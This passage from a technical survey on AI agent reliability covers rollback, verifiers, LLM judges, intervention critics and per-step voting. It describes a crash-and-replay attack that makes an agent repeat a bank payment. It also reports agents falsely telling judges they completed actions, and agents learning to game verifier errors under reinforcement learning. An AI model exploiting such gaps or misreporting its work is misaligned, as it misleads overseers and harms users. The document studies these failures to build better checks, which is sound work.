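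Notes that an agent keeps after a rewind can also be out of date. "I have already installed the library" may no longer be true, though "The wrong setting overwrites the files" still is. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that AgentRewind doesn't explicitly track which notes remain valid, and proposes keeping reusable lessons separate from claims about the abandoned state.

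### A file edit and a sent email

Rollback depends on being able to undo the agent's actions. Suppose an agent handling expense claims writes the wrong amount into a spreadsheet in its working directory, notices three steps later, and rewinds to the decision before the edit. The system restores the old spreadsheet and removes the edit from the agent's context. The files and the context then agree, the agent has a note warning about the amount, and the only lasting effect of the mistake is the lost time.

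Now suppose the agent emails the wrong amount to the employee. After the same rewind, the email is still in the employee's inbox, but the agent's context has no record of sending it. Unless the note mentions the email, the agent will probably send a second one with a different amount and no explanation. Without the rewind, the agent would still have the first email in its context and could tell the employee that the second one is a correction. The version of AgentRewind that restored the context but not the files had the same mismatch.

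Zhuang and colleagues state that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, but it avoids repeating those made before the checkpoint by restoring their recorded results instead of rerunning the commands. MettleBench scores only the files left at the end, so its results provide no evidence about emails or payments.

Returning an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a payee makes the agent's software crash just after a bank transfer. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the language model generates a new number the second time, so the bank pays twice. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that such an action happens only once.

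ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions that survives the rewind. If the agent attempts a logged action again, the system can return the recorded result instead of repeating the action. This works only if someone has identified the action as irreversible. *Planarian* (2026) handles changes on remote systems by recording a compensating action for each one, such as deleting a booking the agent created, and running it during a rollback. This can't undo an email that the employee has already read, so the agent can only send another one.

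Engineers can also delay the irreversible step. If the agent's "send" command only writes the message to an outbox file, a rewind deletes that file like any other. The system sends the message once the finished work has passed a check, and after that a rewind can't recall it.

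## Checking a finished attempt before accepting it

If a system holds an email in an outbox until the finished work passes a check, that check determines what the employee receives. The check may run tests, such as a repaired program's test suite. It may inspect the final state, for example by comparing the amount in a database with the amount on a receipt. Or it may use a language model to judge the record of the whole run, often including screenshots.

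The system can use the verifier's verdict to accept or reject a finished attempt, to decide whether the agent should try again, or to choose among several attempts. Judging a finished attempt should be easier than judging a single proposed action, because the verifier doesn't have to predict what the action will lead to. But the verifier still makes mistakes, and having the agent retry can't remove them.

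### The ceiling on retrying

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability a and a failed one with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. The agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. Each attempt is therefore both correct and accepted with probability pa, and both failed and accepted with probability (1 − p)f.

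A rejection puts the agent back where it began, so it has no effect on whether the eventual acceptance is right. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f),

however many retries the system allows. A limit on retries affects only the chance of getting an acceptance at all. If s = pa + (1 − p)f, the chance of ending with a correct, accepted result within N attempts is

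(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds when the system makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. The table gives the formula's values for p = 0.3 and a = 0.9.

| False-acceptance rate | 1 attempt | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 27% | 43% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.22 | 27% | 52% | 63% | 64% |
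| 0.01 | 27% | 61% | 94% | 97% |

With a single attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate slightly below the agent's own 30%, because it rejects a tenth of the correct results and the agent cannot retry. Retries raise the success rate until it reaches the ceiling. With f = 0.45, three attempts get most of the way there.

False acceptances lower the ceiling far more than false rejections do. With f at 0.01, lowering a from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the ceiling only from 97% to 96%, although the agent then needs about five attempts per acceptance instead of four. Raising f by 0.3 instead, with a still at 0.9, reduces the ceiling to 55%. A judge like the one Im tested on τ²-bench, which accepted more than nine in ten failed runs, could raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 32% at most.

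### Tasks the agent can't solve

The formula treats every task as equally hard. On a task the agent can't solve, p is zero and every accepted attempt is wrong, but an average success rate doesn't reveal such tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, for an average of 30%. With a = 0.9, f = 0.22 and unlimited retries, it ends with a correct result on 43% of tasks, compared with 64% if its success rate were 30% on every task. Acceptances also become less reliable with each retry. Of the results the verifier accepts, 64% are correct on first attempts, 50% on second, 34% on third and 20% on fourth, because impossible tasks make up a growing share of those being retried.

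Real agents have many such tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Iyengar calculates from the measured rates that ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 61% of the problems. The figure would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

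A limit on retries protects against false acceptances on impossible tasks only if the verifier's false-acceptance rate, f, is low. The chance of accepting a wrong result within ten attempts at an impossible task is 10% with f = 0.01 and 92% with f = 0.22.

### Resampling in 2024

In 2024, resampling looked like a way for weak models to catch up with strong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, another 2024 model trained with both methods, try to repair real software faults from SWE-bench Lite. With one attempt per fault, it fixed 15.9%. With 250 attempts per fault, it produced at least one repair that passed the tests for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

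But the tests that picked out the successful repairs also score the benchmark, so f was zero by construction. An engineer with a new fault seldom has a test suite that defines success. Brown and colleagues also tested selection without one, on MATH. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but when majority voting or a learned reward model picked the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

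Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated attempts can improve results when the verifier is imperfect. Their verifier was the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and they used a much more thorough test suite to determine which programs were correct. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

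They then scored a correct result as +1, a false acceptance as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no result as 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the loss from a false acceptance was larger than the gain from a correct result, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The falling accuracy in the example above explains why. If the loss and the gain are equal, the second attempt in that example leaves the average score roughly unchanged and the third lowers it.

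Iyengar's figures from the same exercises seem to contradict this. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests miss, but they also make fewer of them. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% if it succeeds 90% of the time and f is 31%. An engineer who upgrades the agent has to measure f again, because the old figure was measured on the old agent's mistakes.

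### Asking more judges

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A majority of nine independent judges accepts it only 10% of the time. But if the answer is plausible enough to fool each judge 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 73% of the time.

The ceiling depends on the ratio f/a. Voting makes the system accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so more votes lower the ceiling exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

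Iyengar tested this in October 2026 on published answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using verdicts from eight language-model judges. The table compares the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, with the verdict from a single call.

| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
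| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling | About 72% either way | From 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the eight extra calls didn't help. On the science questions, the extra calls helped more as the number of candidate answers grew from 4 to 64. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a similar estimate that nine leading judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

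Changing the selection method didn't help consistently either. Picking the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, reached between 86% and 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below a single judge call. Iyengar recommends labeling a small sample of tasks first and using it to choose the method. Judges have more to misread in an agent's run than in the exam answers tested here.

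### Judges of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured how well language models judge agents' complete runs in a web browser. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, models from 2024 and 2025 trained on feedback as well as by imitation. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs on tasks that ranged from shopping to updating schedules in office software. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

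The researchers compared 12 judges with the experts. Precision, which the ceiling formula gives, is the share of accepted runs that were correct. Recall, or a, is the share of correct runs that were accepted.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the structure of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the same | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, given the same | 64.3% | 89.8% |
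| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. The rules were more precise but missed almost half of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave that answer in a full sentence. Such errors can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the rules (29.5% to 25.6%), but a lower one according to the experts (33.3% to 42.3%).

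The judges' mistakes often came from relying on the agent's own account of what it had done. One agent, asked for the item in the second row and second column, opened an item from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another said that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't. A third was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge described a completed purchase. An agent that misreads a page will usually describe it wrongly too, so a judge that relies on the description repeats the error.

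*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* tries to use demonstrations to reduce this bias towards fluent accounts. Its verifier learns from pairs that compare a trusted demonstrator's action with the agent's alternatives at the same point in a task. The verifier gives each run a total score close to that of its worst step. The paper claims the best precision so far on AgentRewardBench.

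### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier is a more elaborate judge of web runs, which Rosset and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It scores a run in several steps:

1. A language model turns the task into a rubric, a list of separate criteria.
2. It scores each criterion from the text record of the agent's actions.
3. It examines all the screenshots, in portions small enough to handle, and corrects the scores.
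4. It separates failures the agent could have avoided from those it couldn't, and avoids counting the consequences of one mistake as further mistakes.
5. It gives one verdict on the process and another on the outcome.

If a website blocks an agent that has taken every correct step, the attempt can pass on process but fail on outcome. Deciding whether to accept the attempt or retry requires the outcome verdict.

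Much of the design work went into the rubrics, because an error in a rubric affects every later step. Language models often added requirements that weren't in the task. Criteria also overlapped, so the agent could lose points several times for a single mistake. On a task to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, the agent lost a point under one criterion for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The verifier can catch this error only by comparing the agent's text with the screenshots.

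The researchers tested the verifier on runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent that Microsoft released in 2025. Fara-7B learned by imitating recorded runs, without reinforcement learning. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on Microsoft's own set of web tasks, and outside annotators labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The older judges came from two web benchmarks. The table gives outcome errors as percentages.

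| Judge | Model | In-house: failures accepted | In-house: successes rejected | Outside: failures accepted | Outside: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

On the outside set, the Universal Verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (Cohen's κ of 0.58, against 0.53 to 0.57). Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage to its design, since giving the older judges the same model improved their overall agreement only modestly. The model did make a large difference to false acceptances. On the in-house runs, switching to GPT-5.2 cut WebVoyager's false acceptance rate from 45% to 10%, and the new design accounts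 for a further drop of nine points. With GPT-5.2, the older judges also rejected many more successes, which the Universal Verifier largely avoided on the in-house set.

The 1% false acceptance rate is probably too low. The designer refined the verifier by repeatedly running it on the in-house set, which contained only about 60 failed runs, so the true rate could be several percent even on similar tasks. The outside set is a fairer test. The reported accuracy implies that Fara-7B succeeded on only about 18 of the 106 runs there. The verifier accepted roughly 12 of those and, at a false acceptance rate of 8%, about 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed.

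Many papers compare judges by F1, which can hide such differences. On the in-house runs, the WebVoyager judge had an F1 of 0.73 with GPT-4o and 0.69 with GPT-5.2, so the older model looks slightly better. But given the two versions' error rates, retrying could raise the success rate of an agent that succeeds 30% of the time to at most 42% with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-5.2. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting both false acceptances and false rejections alongside F1. One of the verifiers it tested made about 181 more false acceptances per pass over the data than another, with no clear difference in false rejections.

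Lenient judges have also inflated published results. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B has a success rate of 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The lower figure is probably an underestimate because the verifier rejects many real successes, but the gap is too large for those rejections to explain all of it.

Human labels are also imperfect. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues think the annotators had overlooked those failures at first, but they may instead have deferred to a confident explanation. The researchers also reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and counted eight as failures under their own, stricter guidelines.

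### Programs that check documents

A program that checks the final state can't be swayed by persuasive text, but it checks only what its author thought of. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026) reports how much such programs can miss. The researchers, who work at Scale, a company that sells training data and evaluation, used language models to write 603 checking programs for office tasks in fields such as finance and law. Every program gave full marks to a correct reference document, which is the usual test of whether a check works.

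The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases, the document still received full marks. In the other 13, one checklist item caught the error, but the program averaged that item's score with the others, and the total fell by 0.4% to 10.7%.

An expense report with the wrong total would pass such a check if its dates, names and formatting were right. Shi and colleagues recommend making the key facts strict conditions, so that a wrong total fails the whole document. They also recommend testing every checking program on deliberately damaged work before using it. The 38 tasks came from Scale's own collection, so the failure rate may not apply to other tasks, but the test is easy to repeat on other sets.

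Hand-written checks can err in the other direction. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, one task requires the agent to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The checking program compares the result with a reference file once and awards 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1.

Language-model judges avoid some of this rigidity, but they can only grade what the system gives them. One judge gave a perfect financial memo only half marks because the software had extracted the text and left out the charts. It also marked some chart items correct while labeling them unverifiable. Once a vision model processed the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and a memo whose chart showed a gain instead of a loss fell to 0.35. Judges can also be inconsistent. Scale's production judge gave three identical copies of one output scores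 of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Scale uses programs for whatever they can check exactly and a judge for the rest.

### Choosing among complete attempts

A verifier can pick the best of several finished attempts even if it can't determine whether any of them is good enough. Iyengar measured the benefit for a software agent from R2E-Gym, a 2025 project that fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on demonstrated runs. The agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 faults from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. A language model estimated the probability that each repair was correct, and the system picked at random from the repairs whose probability was above a threshold.

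A single attempt picked at random fixed 32.5% of the faults. With only one attempt to judge, rejecting repairs that the verifier scored below 50% lowered this to 25.1%; the first column of the ceiling table shows why. Over budgets of 1 to 16 attempts, choosing the best threshold for each budget gained an average of 3.6 points over picking an attempt at random. Thresholds chosen using other faults achieved nearly all of that gain. They used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

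The gain was small partly because the verifier was better at recognising easy faults than good repairs. It scored a correct repair above an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two came from anywhere in the data. This fell to 75% when both were attempts at the same fault, which is the comparison used in selection.

Some wrong repairs also pass the benchmark's own tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found passing but known-incorrect repairs for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25% of tasks from R2E-Gym. The attacker was searching for gaps in the tests, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary successes are false. But selection can favour repairs that exploit the same gaps, and these would count as gains on the benchmark.

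A more sensitive score can improve the choice between runs. A judge that marks runs from 1 to 20 often gives two different runs the same mark. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose the most likely mark for both of two runs is 15, with a probability of 60%. If the remaining 40% is on 18 for one run and on 8 for the other, their averages are 16.2 and 12.2, which breaks the tie.

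Such ties affected 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the successful run scored higher in 73.1% of pairs, and finer scores raised this to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations and scoring three criteria separately brought similar improvements, to about 78%, which still leaves more than one comparison in five wrong. The paper's headline result, 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks completed, doesn't measure what selection added, because it also depends heavily on the strong agents that produced the runs.

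An agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, tried twice to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both attempts produced a faster query. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the other, it created a new database and never checked the queries on the real one. The final queries look equally plausible, so a judge needed the record of each run to tell the attempts apart.

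*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* applies selection to agents that operate a desktop. Its Behavior Judge turns each run into a written account of what the agent did and compares these accounts, which is easier than comparing long series of screenshots. However, results on desktop benchmarks should be interpreted with some care. AI Engineer describes an experiment in which Pierluca D'Oro and collaborators at Meta saved one successful run per task and replayed its clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On the OSWorld and MobileWorld benchmarks, this blind replay did at least as well as the model that had supplied the runs. If a task always starts from the same state, a lucky run counts as much as a robust one, and selection can pick lucky runs.

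An agent that makes several complete attempts also needs a safe place to make them. Eight attempts at an expense claim would file eight claims unless the agent works on copies and the system submits only the chosen one. Coding agents can easily work this way, but a robot would have to put every object back between attempts.

### Accepted runs as demonstrations

Developers also use verifiers to decide which runs the next agent should imitate. Microsoft, for example, trained its *Fara-1.5* agents by supervised fine-tuning on runs that three verifiers had scored for correctness, efficiency and how the agent handled critical points. When a verifier wrongly accepts a failed run, that run becomes a demonstration in the training data. At the Universal Verifier's error rates on the outside set, keeping every accepted run from a weak agent would produce a dataset in which more than a third of the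 demonstrations were failures. Stricter filtering or a stronger agent would reduce that share.

Reinforcement learning against a verifier also risks teaching the agent which mistakes the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the agent can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they cite, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock reasoning phrase, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". A team that has trained an agent against one verifier therefore needs a different one to check the agent's finished work.

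## How imperfect checks add up over long tasks

A layer that works well on a single step may do little for a task of a thousand steps. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability 1%, errors are independent of each other, and any error left unrepaired ruins the task. The agent then completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. (The quadratic bound from the first section counts wrong steps, whereas this counts flawless runs.)

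A layer that catches 80% of errors and fixes 90% of the ones it catches removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of errors. This cuts a per-step error rate of 1% to 0.28% and raises the success rate over 100 steps to 75.5%. Over 1,000 steps, the success rate is still only 6.1%. The layer would have to remove 97.2% of errors to raise that to about 75%.

The calculation so far assumes that the layer never interferes with a correct step. Suppose it also raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps, and a tenth of those steps become wrong as a result. This adds 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5 percentage points, to the per-step error rate.

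| | Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 1.000% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| Layer without false alarms | 0.280% | 75.5% | 6.1% |
| Layer with false alarms | 0.775% | 45.9% | 0.04% |

False alarms do so much damage because most steps are correct. In 100 steps, the layer raises about five false alarms and less than one real alarm on average. If it raised false alarms on 7.3% of correct steps, it would create as many errors as it removed.

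### When errors are not independent or not fatal

Agents correct some errors without help. The desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied resolved 54.8% of theirs. At that rate, the agent in the example would complete 100 steps about 64% of the time without any layer, and a layer that mostly caught the same errors would add little. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports less recovery in another set of long runs, where the first error tended to come early and accuracy per step never recovered.

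Errors also cluster. In runs of 20 to 200 steps on software engineering, computer use and scientific tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Self-conditioning may be part of the reason. If the first error is fatal, this clustering doesn't change the success rate, but it can mislead an engineer who estimates the error rate by counting all wrong steps. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps after a correct one and 60% after a wrong one. In the long run 11% of its steps are wrong, and an engineer who applied that rate to every step would calculate a 9.5% chance of completing 20 steps without error. The real chance is 36%, because only the 5% rate applies until the first error.

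For the same average error rate, uneven difficulty lowers the success rate when it varies between steps and raises it when it varies between runs. If one step in 100 always fails and the rest never do, the average error rate is 1%, but the success rate is zero. If half the runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate, the average is again 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, and so do half of 1,000-step runs. Chen and colleagues' survey concludes that independent errors are a useful baseline rather than an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. Nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

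### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how interventions affect whole runs. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict, during a run, whether the agent will fail. On tasks it had not trained on, this critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen example from a failed run than to one from a successful run.

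When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The agents used three models from 2025. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 learned through both imitation and reinforcement learning, while Qwen-3-8B learned mainly by imitating larger Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first without intervention and then with the best of four variants.

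| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (research tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Intervention never helped on the first two benchmarks, even with the best variant chosen after the fact. The GAIA results come from only 30 tasks, but MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be noise. Predicting a failure doesn't give the agent a better action, and MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after only 12% of interventions.

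Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p exceeds d/(r + d). In the running example, the layer with false alarms rescues 37% of the runs that would have failed and spoils 39% of those that would have succeeded. It still helps, because 63% of runs would have failed. With the same r and d, it would lower the success rate of any agent that already succeeded more than about half the time.

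Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating r and d on 50 tasks before using a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points. The formula necessarily fits the pilot data, because r and d were estimated from them. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The estimate of d is also fragile, because an agent that seldom succeeds provides few successes from which to estimate it.

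Increasing the critic's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters did not make it more accurate, and the researchers calculate that even perfect prediction would add at most 4 to 8 points.

### Voting on every step

A system can keep its error rate low enough for very long tasks if it can check every step by repeating it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

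It used gpt-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. For each move, MAKER works as follows:

1. It gives the model the rules, the previous move, the positions of all the disks and the strategy.
2. The model answers with one move and the positions that result.
3. MAKER discards answers that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens.
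4. It keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning positions to a new call, which receives no other history.

The prompt therefore contains a complete solution method. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move of another disk. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure a million times, and gives no evidence that it could find one.

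The voting rule is powerful because errors have to pile up before a wrong answer can win. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A race that the wrong answer wins by k votes contains k more wrong votes than right ones. Swapping every vote gives a race that the right answer wins, and that race is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. So the wrong answer wins with probability

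1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.998 and k = 3, the chance of an error on each move is about 8 in a billion. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 99.2%, compared with 1.5% for k = 2. In the running example, where p is 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance of success over 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 99.9%.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. At these error rates, a lead of three takes little more than three valid samples per step, or about 3.2 million samples for the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because its projected total cost was the lowest among the proprietary models they tested, even though o3-mini made fewer errors per step. They estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars.

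They describe the model's error rate on short answers as roughly one in a thousand. They also report that, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. That implies an error rate of at most about 0.14%, slightly lower than the 0.2% assumed above. Requiring a three-vote lead would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run for any error rate up to about 0.36%.

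### When every sample makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that errors in different samples are independent. An early test supported this, because two independent passes over 10,000 random steps had no errors in common. On the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them reduced these shared errors considerably, probably because malformed answers often contain wrong moves too.

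One step, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list from the bottom disk to the top one, and in the published wrong answers it read the list backwards. It mistook disk 14 for the top of a peg whose top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. The correct answer also benefited from luck, because two groups of wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but wrote the resulting positions differently, so MAKER counted their votes separately. A few lines of code that checked whether moves were legal could have rejected both groups.

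Voting makes a step less reliable when most samples share the same mistake. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.4 and an answer wins once it leads by k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would raise that figure. A single such step limits the success rate of the whole task to at most 23%, however reliable the other steps are.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle thousands of times shorter than MAKER's, in which two equal rows of pieces swap places. They again gave the model the strategy, asked for one move per call and used the same voting rule, which required a three-vote lead. With o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation to reason before answering, the system solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side (143 moves) but only 16% with 12 a side (168 moves).

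The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. In those cases, it usually chose the right move but dropped a piece when writing out a long row of identical pieces. Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline had no check for missing pieces. MAKER's format check confirms that every disk appears exactly once, and a similar count of the pieces would reject these boards.

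The remedy applies when the first samples disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the current move by a vote among these predictions. Predictions from the earlier position count only if they match the move already made. This raised success with 12 pieces a side to 56%, but used about 4.4 times as many tokens. It can't help if the first samples all agree on a wrong answer. The difficult steps differed between models, so mixing models might also help.

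### Tasks without small, checkable steps

MAKER needs someone to divide the task in advance into steps that a model usually gets right, and to know what information each step requires. It also needs equivalent answers to match exactly so that it can count votes. Copying dates and amounts from receipts into an expense system nearly meets these requirements. Deciding whether an employee had a good reason for a late claim doesn't, because no short procedure settles it and several differently worded answers could be acceptable.

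Fixing a software bug is also a poor fit. The agent doesn't know at the start which files matter, what it learns from one may change the whole plan, and two correct fixes can share almost no code. A program could group equivalent fixes by testing their behavior, but it would need good tests. A robot's sampled movements never match exactly, and its cameras don't capture the full state of the world, so it can't be passed on to the next call.

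Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that extending MAKER to tasks where the model has to devise the plan is still an open problem. In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini agents proposed ways to split up multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. However, multiplication has an unambiguous answer and well-known ways of dividing the work.

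### Small scoring errors that grow

When answers don't match exactly, a system can choose steps by score instead of by vote. A process verifier scores unfinished work, ideally by estimating how likely it is to end well. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) showed how a small bias in those scores can grow over a long sequence.

Their example uses strings of the letters a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a finished string is acceptable if it contains no c. All acceptable strings should be equally likely, but the verifier overrates every unfinished string that ends in a by 10%. If the system picks each letter in proportion to the base model's probability times the verifier's score, it never picks c, but it picks a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%.

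This bias hardly matters for one letter. In a string of 100 letters, the expected number of a's is 52.4 instead of 50, about half a standard deviation too many. In a string of 10,000, it is 5,238 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. At that length, the system almost never produces a typical acceptable string. In general, the distance from the correct distribution grows with the size of the bias times the square root of the length, until it reaches its maximum.

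Their algorithm, VGB, can also take steps back. At each point it does nothing with probability one half, and otherwise chooses among these moves:

- It can add a step, with weight equal to the base model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result.
- It can erase the last step, with weight equal to the verifier's score for the current unfinished work.

A higher verifier score makes VGB more likely both to add a step and to erase it later. If the verifier overrates strings ending in "a" by 10%, both moves get 10% more weight, and the two effects cancel over many moves. Backtracking also helps when a verifier recognises a bad step only after the next one, because a system that can only move forward can no longer undo it.

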